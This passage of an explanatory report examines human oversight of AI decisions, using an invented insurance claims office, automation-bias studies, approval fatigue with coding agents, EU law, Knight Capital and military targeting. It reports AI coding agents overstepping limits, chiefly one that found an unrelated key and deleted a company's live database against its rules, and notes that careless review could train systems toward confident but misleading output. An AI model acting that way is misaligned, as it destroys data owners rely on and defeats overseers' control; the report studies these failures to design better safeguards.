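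The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the group with error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning. The group with flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower, and was 18.3 points less accurate in choosing the leading diagnosis. AI-Rx describes this as the effect of exposure to AI, but both groups had access to AI, so the trial measured the harm from wrong advice. It can't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI. The trial was also small and used written cases. Even so, these physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice after a 20-hour course, which is far more training than most claims handlers will get.

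*Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers.

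The claims office's AI would gain the same credibility through ordinary use. If it is wrong on 2 per cent of claims, a handler sees an average of 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one.

At least one study found less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the researchers counted 12 cases of harm from a pathologist adopting its error. The model's developers ran this trial, so they had an interest in the result. But these were a real model's mistakes, and they may have been easier to recognise than errors that an experimenter chose. The office can't copy a value of m from medicine, so it will have to measure its own.

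### When nearly every answer is yes

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asked all users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic says people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which it calls approval fatigue. It later put the acceptance rate at 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), when it made an automated check the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

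A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If the claims AI is wrong on 5 per cent of claims, perfect reviewers will approve 95 per cent of its recommendations. Reviewers who catch half of the errors will approve 97.5 per cent, and those who check nothing will approve them all. The whole range is only five percentage points, and it shrinks as the AI improves.

A better test is to plant an error and count how many reviewers stop it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, which would make m about 0.86. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

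These testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own files. Anthropic also published the study to support making the automated check the default, so an independent replication would be more convincing. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users probably rejected some sound plans because they wanted something else. Still, people seem much more willing to disagree when they see the whole plan than when they see a single command.

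### Approving each step or watching the work

If people can't stay alert through hundreds of requests, they could watch the work instead of approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) argues for this using records from Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40 per cent.

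Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions.

Anthropic sees these trends as a change in how people supervise. A beginner approves each action beforehand and so rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, and that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

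The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* drew a more modest conclusion from the same figures, that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The intervention rate nearly doubles with experience, but even experienced users don't intervene in about 91 of every 100 turns.

It is also unclear how many interruptions catch an error. In Anthropic's breakdown, 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user already had enough help. The figures don't count cases where a user should have interrupted but didn't. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users at the start, and Anthropic notes that they may take on harder work, which needs more human input.

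In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that people can monitor an agent well for long. An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can review them. Somebody who rarely has to act loses track of what the agent is doing, and then has to take over at the hardest moment. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that overseeing an agent gradually erodes the skills needed to oversee it.

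Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make the software worse. AI companies often train their systems on human feedback. If a tired handler approves whatever reads smoothly, and the company treats her approval as a sign of quality, the system will learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Later reviewers will then find its errors even harder to spot. They present this as a risk and haven't measured it in a deployed system.

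Their position paper gathers other people's evidence, including developers' accounts of their own experience. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, take a similar view after fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They warn that an agent with a goal can also decide how to pursue it, and that a small mistake can spread through several systems. Passi co-wrote both works, so neither independently supports the other.

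Anthropic and Mitchell and colleagues agree that people review poorly when they face endless approval requests. They disagree about whether someone who has stopped approving each step will still notice when to intervene. Anthropic estimates that people had some involvement in 87 per cent of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on complex ones. It explains that approving each step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, people are stepping back from the work where mistakes are hardest for them to see.

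Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested people who were approving requests, so it doesn't show how well people catch errors when monitoring. A fairer comparison would plant errors in long unattended sessions and count how many users interrupted in time. Until somebody does this, the evidence against constant approval is much stronger than the evidence for monitoring.

Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In a claims office, the AI may decide a claim in less than a second, too fast for anyone to interrupt. Staff would instead have to monitor totals and averages, such as refusals per hour or the average payment to each garage. A handler would notice if fraud referrals jumped from 60 a day to 200, but she couldn't tell from the total which of the usual 60 were wrong. The office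 can monitor small payments this way, but somebody still has to read each fraud referral.

### Designing the check

Fewer checks leave more time for each one, but the office also has to choose what the reviewer sees. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all of it together. This would help in the earlier example, where an AI misreads one garage's invoices three times a day. Handlers who take claims in order of arrival may each see one slightly high payment and approve it. If the screen groups claims by garage, one handler sees the same odd figure three times.

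Explaining the AI's reasoning may help less than managers expect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

#### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

In the £40 fraud check described earlier, the investigator reaches a view before she sees the AI's recommendation. This order guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. If she also writes her view down, the office has a record of her independent judgment.

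Recording a view first doesn't guarantee that people will stick to it when they should. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw the AI's advice. Across 560 assessments, they switched 67 times to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in the other 38. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent. The 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all assessments, but people must have accepted a higher share of the AI's wrong advice, because the total includes assessments in which the AI was right.

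*AI Consilium* also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but working with the AI was not automatically better than using the AI alone.

Deciding first is therefore worth the extra time mainly where errors have serious consequences. Because the investigator's first view is on record, the office can also send a case where it conflicts with the AI's answer to a second investigator, who decides without seeing either. Nobody then has to choose between defending her opinion and giving way.

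#### Planting errors to measure the miss rate

The office can measure m by planting known errors in the queue. If it plants five a day for 20 working days and reviewers catch 50 of the 100, the true catch rate is probably between 40 and 60 per cent. A hundred errors are enough to judge the team, but each of the 21 reviewers would see only about five, which is far too few to judge any one person.

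The software must stop every planted error that a reviewer approves from reaching a customer. The planted errors should resemble the AI's actual mistakes, including some that reviewers can catch only by reading the full file. If almost everyone misses a wrong referral because the summary left out a burst pipe, the office should fix the summary before it retrains the handlers.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviewers who disagree with the AI less often as they tire. Missed planted errors can trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a manager could reuse the data in performance reviews. Handlers would then have good reason to get better at spotting planted errors, which may not make them better at spotting real ones.

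#### Protecting the authority to refuse

A handler may be allowed to reject any recommendation but still have good reason not to. In the claims office, accepting a recommendation takes one click, while changing it requires a written reason. If her manager also counts claims per hour, every refusal makes her look slow. The office should make both choices equally easy and remove the hourly target for reviewers. She should also be able to send a claim back when there is too little evidence, without having to prove the AI is wrong.

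Mitchell and colleagues want reviewers to be independent of anyone who benefits when the AI's output is approved. For example, the manager who bought the claims system shouldn't decide the reviewers' bonuses. If a manager overrules a reviewer's refusal to approve an output, the manager should sign the decision, so that reviewers' names don't appear on payments or letters they tried to stop.

### What the law requires of reviewers

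Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and pricing life or health insurance, but not handling household claims, so the invented office would probably fall outside this duty.

As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret the system's output. They must also be able to intervene, and to override, reverse or disregard that output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

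Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per case or a maximum miss rate. An organisation could warn its reviewers about automation bias and still have a serious problem with it, as the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests. Testing reviewers with planted errors would give the organisation much better evidence that its oversight works than a training certificate would.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

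Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Refusing a large insurance claim would probably be significant enough to qualify.

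Under guidance from European data protection authorities, having somebody click "approve" is generally not enough to stop a decision from counting as "solely" automated. The review must be meaningful, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. An insurer whose investigators nearly always follow an AI's fraud score should therefore not assume it is exempt from Article 22 just because the AI only advises.

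California banned AI-only firing decisions in September 2026. As with the GDPR, the ban's effect depends largely on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as AI-only. A manager who reads the worker's file and hears her side has plainly made a decision, but a manager who approves 50 dismissals in an hour has done little more than sign them.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes closer to describing a workable review. It advises organisations to decide in advance where an agent needs human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to check that human oversight remains effective.

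### Who takes the blame

Requiring a person's approval also affects whom people blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person overseeing an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. The person protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure she had limited control over.

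One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve had stuck open, but the operators acted as if it were closed. Much of the blame fell on them, even though the light had misled them.

A handler with 58 seconds per claim is in a similar position. Suppose she approves a wrong refusal because the summary left out a page of the policy. When the customer complains three months later, the record shows the handler's name and the time she clicked "approve", but not the missing page or the other 499 claims she had to review that day.

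The record would be fairer if the office followed Bader's advice to save what the software summarised and preselected, and also recorded how many claims the reviewer had to check. The manager who set that workload should sign for it too. Planted errors can also help show where responsibility lies. If 18 of the office's 21 reviewers approve the same planted error, disciplining the one who later approves a real error will not make the next customer safer.

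## Limiting speed and scale and preparing to undo mistakes

However well handlers review the AI's work, some faults will get past them. The office can still limit how many customers a fault reaches before somebody stops it. It can estimate this exposure with a simple formula:

exposure = decisions per day × error rate × days until the fault is stopped.

Suppose the office lets the AI decide all 2,000 claims a day, which is more than the starting levels allow. A software update raises the error rate to 10 per cent and nobody notices for five days. The AI then makes 2,000 × 0.10 × 5 = 1,000 wrong decisions, about 500 more than it would have made at its usual 5 per cent.

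| Arrangement | Automatic decisions a day | Days until the fault is stopped | Wrong automatic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 2,000 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Cap of 400 a day | 400 | 5 | 200 |
| Daily check | 2,000 | 1 | 200 |
| Both | 400 | 1 | 40 |

The two limits work so well together because the formula multiplies them. But the table includes only automatic decisions, and under the cap handlers still have to decide the other 1,600 claims. If they start from the same faulty recommendations and miss half of the errors, another 80 wrong decisions a day reach customers, or 400 over five days. With the cap alone, the total is then 600 wrong decisions instead of 200. However, handlers would also reject about 80 recommendations a day instead of the usual 40, so somebody might notice the fault sooner.

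The last term in the formula runs until the system stops, which may be long after somebody sees that something is wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost control of a trading program that involved no AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in the order settling its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

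According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter this function used to determine when an order was complete, without retesting the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch, but a technician didn't copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

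When the market opened, the eighth server ran the old function. With no working counter, it kept sending orders to the market for customer orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million.

The firm had several chances to limit the damage. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails naming the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could halt trading. Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen didn't display the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop an order.

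Knight then made things worse by trying to undo the change. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function began running on those servers too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in handling a serious incident, including deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

### Caps on value and volume

A value cap limits how much the AI may pay on one claim. If the claims office sets it at £500, about 100 of the 1,700 daily payments go to a handler first. Those customers wait longer, and a fraudster who learns about the cap will claim £499.

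A cap on each payment also doesn't prevent a large number of small mistakes. Knight limited the price of each order to within 9.5 per cent of the market price, but that control couldn't detect that the firm was sending far too many orders. The office therefore needs a limit on the daily total as well, and perhaps on the number of payments to any one garage or bank account.

A volume cap can be expensive because it applies even on days when nothing is wrong. Suppose all 2,000 claims were small payments, where an error costs £30. With a cap of 400, handlers would review the other 1,600 at £3 each. The review would save 75p a claim in ordinary errors, so the net cost would be £3,600 a day. Checking 100 payments at the end of each day costs £200 and, if the first check catches the fault, reduces exposure as much as the cap does. For small payments, the office should spend its money on finding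 faults sooner.

A tight cap makes more sense for a new system, or for decisions whose errors take weeks to find. The office can also set a loose cap of, say, 2,200 claims a day. This would have no effect on an ordinary day and would not reduce an error rate of 10 per cent, but it would stop software that had started paying every claim repeatedly.

### Releasing a change to a few cases first

The office could have given the faulty update only 5 per cent of claims, chosen at random, while the old version handled the rest. In five days, the update would then have decided 500 claims and got about 50 of them wrong. Random choice matters because an update that gets only simple claims will look better than it is.

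Limiting a release this way delays the benefit of a good update. If the new version is wrong on 2 per cent of claims instead of 5, keeping it to 100 claims a day for ten working days leads to about 570 errors that a full release would have avoided. A small release can also fail to reveal a fault that affects one claim in a thousand.

Knight installed its code in stages, on a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the trading programme that used the code began on 1 August, so the orders that exposed the missing installation all arrived that morning. An organisation can learn from a staged release only if it also introduces live cases in stages.

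### Automatic stops

An automatic stop halts the system when a measurement crosses a preset limit. The best measurements are ones the software can count immediately, such as payments per hour, the share of claims refused, or the number of payments sent compared with the number of claims received. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a control of this last kind, which would have compared the orders leaving its program with those entering it.

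Error rates are harder to use because a person has to find the errors. Suppose handlers check 100 random decisions a day and recognise every mistake. At the usual error rate of 5 per cent, they will find about 5 mistakes a day, and about 10 after the faulty update.

| Stop when the day's 100 checks find | Chance of stopping on the first day of the fault | Chance of a false alarm on a normal day |
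|---|---|---|
| 10 or more errors | 55% | 3% |
| 8 or more errors | 79% | 13% |

With the line at 10, the office will take nearly two days on average to stop the fault, and the AI will make about 360 wrong decisions instead of 200. With the line at 8, the office will stop the AI when nothing is wrong with it about once every eight working days. Handlers will have to take over the whole queue each time, and after a few false alarms somebody will probably suggest turning the stop off.

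The office must also decide how the software stops and restarts. If it halts after paying a claim but before recording the payment, it may pay again when it restarts. It should finish or cancel the claim it is processing, pass the rest to handlers, and stay off until a named person has found out why it stopped.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company was using Cursor, an AI programming tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a problem with login details. It searched for another digital key and found one in an unrelated file. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything,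 it used the key to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane says both Cursor's instructions and his company's own rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless asked. Such instructions affect what an agent attempts, but they can't block a command it tries to run.

The ordinary backups seemed to have been deleted along with the volume, and the latest copy Crane could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest of the data.

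Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer is running again with all of its data, and Tom's Hardware also describes the restoration as apparently complete. Hoodline (2026) reports that the data came from off-site backups that Railway keeps for disasters. The recovery did not undo the disruption to the rental firms that Saturday.

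### Delays

A delay before a decision takes effect gives people time to reverse it. Before the PocketOS incident, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind, but a program that sent the same command directly to Railway's systems deleted the volume at once. After the incident, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to both routes.

The claims office could easily make the same mistake. It might hold payments until five o'clock if a handler approves them on screen, but let the AI send money immediately through its own connection to the bank. Somebody should list every way a payment can be sent and test the delay on each.

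For refusals, the office could use the delay to write to the customer, explain why it expects to refuse the claim, and give her a week to send missing documents. She is the person most likely to spot a mistake. But honest customers would wait longer for a final answer, and handlers would have to read what they send.

### Narrow access rights

PocketOS had created the key for adding and removing web addresses, but the key could also delete databases. Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict a key to one kind of task. Abdelwahab replies that keys could be limited to a workspace or a single project, but admits that this option wasn't obvious when creating a key. On either account, the agent could do far more than its owner had intended.

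In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu describes this kind of failure as authority that comes from default settings or broad consent without meaningful control by the user. The PocketOS case closely fits this framework. He recommends spending limits, task boundaries and permission that the user can withdraw, but doesn't test whether these measures reduce harm.

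For the claims office, narrow access would mean a bank connection that can pay only accounts already listed on a policy, up to the value cap. The AI could not delete records or change its own limits. Handlers would have to deal with every customer who has changed banks, and IT staff would have to maintain several sets of permissions. People avoid that work by creating one key with access to everything, so the office should regularly look for such keys and remove them.

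### Restoring a saved state

The office has three ways to undo a wrong decision that has taken effect. The simplest is to restore a saved copy of its records. This works well if software has deleted or corrupted data, but using it to reverse wrong decisions also removes correct ones. If the office goes back to Monday night's copy on Wednesday evening, it loses the records of two days' claims, about 4,000 decisions, most of them right. Restoring the records also does not recover money that has already been paid.

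A backup copy also has to survive whatever destroys the original. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes how in February 2026 he lost a site that held two and a half years of students' coursework. He had let Claude Code run commands that create and remove cloud systems, and one of them removed the live site. Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a set-up mistake on a new laptop that led the automation to treat the live system as safe to delete.

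The automatic backups vanished too, and Grigorev had never fully tested restoring from them. Amazon's cloud service found a copy that he couldn't see and restored the database, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion. He and Crane both recovered their data from copies that they couldn't reach themselves and had no reason to count on.

A Russian news report, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

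Grigorev now tests restoring the database every night. A program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to confirm that it works. This is better evidence that the backup is usable than a message that the backup succeeded, though a query that counts rows won't show whether the data in them is correct.

Knight's engineers went back to an earlier state that turned out to be dangerous, which is another reason to rehearse. A trial on a disconnected copy might have revealed the danger. Rehearsals also need care. In October 2011 Knight ran a weekend disaster test with artificial data, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday.

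### Compensating for a wrong decision

When the office can't restore the earlier state, it can take a compensating action, a new step that offsets the old one. It can ask for an overpayment back, pay a refused claim with interest, or ask everyone it sent a fraud marker to to delete it. The original decision stays in the records, with the correction beside it.

Limits on exposure also reduce the work of undoing mistakes, because finding the wrong decisions can take longer than correcting them. If the faulty update's 1,000 errors follow the usual mix of claims, about 120 of them are wrong refusals. The office doesn't know which ones, so it has to reread all 1,200 refusals from those five days. At half an hour each, that takes 600 hours, or more than three and a half days' work for all 21 reviewers. With both the cap and the daily check, the AI would have made only 48 refusals before the stop,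 and rereading them would take 24 hours.

The office can shorten the search by recording which version of the software handled each claim and what information it used. If the update misread one type of form, staff can pull just the claims that included that form.

A rehearsal should use the real process on a small scale. The office could deliberately make a mistaken payment of £10 to an employee's account and time how long it takes to recover the money. It may find that the bank needs a signature from somebody who is on holiday, or that the template letter threatens the customer with legal action over the office's own mistake.

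### What appeals leave uncorrected

An appeal can correct an error that the office doesn't know about, but only if the customer notices the error and contests it, which rarely happens in American health insurance. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that customers with insurance bought through the public marketplaces appealed fewer than 1 per cent of denied claims. Insurers upheld 66 per cent of the denials they reconsidered, so appeals overturned at most about one denial in 300.

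People appeal more often in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public scheme for older Americans. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients appealed 11.5 per cent of denied requests for advance approval of treatment, and that 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. More than 90 per cent of all denials still stood.

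The success rate of appeals is high enough that a patient's failure to appeal is poor evidence that the insurer was right. Some patients may not know they can object. MedCity News (2025) reports KFF's finding that only 40 per cent of consumers think they have a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. Still, we can't conclude that four in five of the other denials were mistakes too. People with strong cases, or with a doctor willing to help, are probably more likely to appeal, and an insurer may change its decision because the appeal included a document that the first request lacked.

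If the claims office's customers appealed at the Medicare Advantage rate and always won, appeals would correct about 14 of the 120 wrong refusals. At the marketplace rate, they would correct about one.

The office should therefore treat a successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. If one customer wins because the AI misread a plumber's invoice, staff should look for every other refusal involving the same kind of invoice and correct those without waiting for complaints. The office should also rehearse appeals. A manager could create a fictitious customer, refuse her claim and ask a colleague to appeal using only the information in the refusal letter. The colleague might find that the phone number reaches someone who can't change the decision.

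### Can anyone stop or roll back an agent?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that emergency stops and rollbacks will work well for AI agents. Someone must specify in advance which events trigger an automatic stop, but an agent working alone in unfamiliar situations may fail in ways that nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and some actions leave none. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button, or something similar, that halts them in a safe state. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore think the Act naively assumes that people can stop agents safely in this way.

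Their point about triggers is too strong for faults that build up through repetition. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, counting both the shares it had bought and those it had sold. At an average pace, it would have passed the $2 million limit within the first second. An automatic link between that limit and the program could have stopped almost all of the trading, without anyone at Knight having to foresee that a technician would miss a server. The limit might have been too low for normal business, but Knight would have reached even one a hundred times higher in less than a minute and a half.

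The objection is much stronger for a single destructive act. The PocketOS agent sent one command, so there was no rising total to measure, and a stop that reacted to the deletion would have come too late. A delay on deletion or a key that couldn't delete would have helped, and neither requires predicting why an agent might try to delete something.

Gardhouse and colleagues are right that no rollback can reverse some actions, such as sending a refusal letter. The claims office can let the AI act alone only where a safe state exists and require approval everywhere else. This gives up some of the speed that made the AI attractive, as Gardhouse and colleagues also point out.

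The response works best when an organisation can list everything its system can do. Somebody could make that list in an afternoon for the claims AI, which has three main decisions and one bank connection. But the owner of a general-purpose agent that can write programs, search files and use any key it finds may not know that a dangerous action is available until the agent takes it. Stopping one copy of the agent also may not stop others it has started. For an agent like that, the office should remove tools and keys until it can list everything the agent can still do, and test the stop on everything on that list.

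## Decisions that are urgent and cannot be undone

The claims office can usually handle an irreversible decision by having a person check it before the AI acts. This fails when waiting also does irreversible harm. Suppose an AI on a hospital ward recommends a drug for a patient who is getting worse. A doctor should check the recommendation because the wrong drug could injure her permanently, but ten minutes without the right drug could too.

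The review-cost rule covers this case because r, the cost of a review, includes the harm from delay. In an invented example, an AI recommends the wrong drug for 5 per cent of patients, each error takes 100 days of healthy life from a patient, and a ten-minute check catches half of the errors. The check saves an average of 2.5 days per patient. If each minute of delay takes a tenth of a day from each of the other 95 per cent of patients, the delay loses an average of 0.95 days per patient, so the check is worth making. If those patients are deteriorating five times as fast, the average loss is 4.75 days, and the doctor does better to give the drug immediately.

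A shorter check may still be worthwhile, even for the patients who are deteriorating fast. If a two-minute look at their allergies catches a third of the errors, it saves about 1.7 days and loses 0.95.

### How the cost of waiting grows

A deteriorating patient gets a little worse with every minute of delay. When a missile is approaching a ship, waiting does almost no harm until the defenders run out of time, and then they may lose the ship. If the missile is 60 seconds away and the ship's gun needs 15 seconds to stop it, the crew has time for a 40-second check but not a 50-second one.

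Failing to act can be as irreversible as acting wrongly. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Port Shuaiba, Kuwait. According to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), the soldiers had sheltered in bunkers since 7am, a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9.38, and the drone struck some 20 minutes later. Some survivors dispute the Army's conclusion that it made every effort to protect them.

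CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* says that defending forces intercepted most of the Iranian strikes but didn't detect the deadly drone. Software with more authority to fire couldn't have shot down a drone that no sensor had found. If commanders had kept the soldiers in the bunkers for longer as a precaution, they could have reversed that decision at any time, though they couldn't have kept everyone there for the whole war.

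### Two jobs in one headquarters

During a training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, a brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used AI to help write its operations orders, the documents that set out each unit's tasks. Captains Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, who served on the brigade's staff, describe the work in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

Twelve hours into planning, the lead plans officer talked through a defensive operation at a map for 20 minutes while other officers added details. Software transcribed the discussion, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had produced a first draft of the order in the Army's format. The brigade completed three orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours.

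The AI's output contained errors that could have killed people in a real battle: wrong unit names, inverted phase lines (map lines used to coordinate units' movements), invented control measures, and some travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains say that section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to assume the output was right. The captains can't count any errors that everybody missed, and they had no brigade working without AI for comparison.

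The officers had a good chance of catching mistakes because they had just made the plan themselves. They could also correct the draft easily until the brigade issued it. They did not use AI to devise the plan, authorise fire, accept risk or sign orders.

When an AI system nominates a target, it proposes a site for attack by adding a line to a list. An officer can delete the line, as she could with any other draft, but she may know nothing about the site except what the system displays. To find an error, she needs recent images or intelligence from another source before the missile arrives.

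Other jobs in a headquarters fall between these two. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, propose using AI to plan ammunition deliveries to artillery units. A headquarters might reasonably start with these levels of authority:

| Job | What staff can check the output against | When an error becomes hard to undo | Starting authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an order from a discussion | The transcript, the map and their own memory | When units act on the order | Acts after approval, with an officer signing the order |
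| Planning ammunition deliveries | Stock counts and road reports | When a unit runs short in a fight | Acts after approval for units in combat; routine deliveries reviewed afterwards |
| Nominating a fixed site for attack | Fresh evidence from outside the system | When the weapon hits | Advises only |

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

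The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American records still classed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main database used for targeting.

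Staff prepared the target list with Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 kinds of data. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that much of the work on the list took several minutes instead of the hours it used to take. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, those staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide.

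Much of this account rests on unnamed officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation, the findings of which haven't been released. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which also relies on unnamed sources, says senior officials intend to withhold the report until after the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing.

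*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that some former military officials blame people rather than AI, because people had supplied Maven with outdated information. This is compatible with the investigators' account, since people failed to correct the record and others may then have trusted the software to detect the error.

Military Times also reports that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Better object recognition might not have saved the school, because the known error was in a database entry about the site's use.

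Urgency also doesn't explain why nobody corrected that entry, since the military had about nine years to notice the new walls. The pressure on the day came from a decision to hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, so delaying the whole attack might have led to deaths. Leaving one unchecked building off the first day's list would probably have done much less harm.

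### Scope, training and incident records

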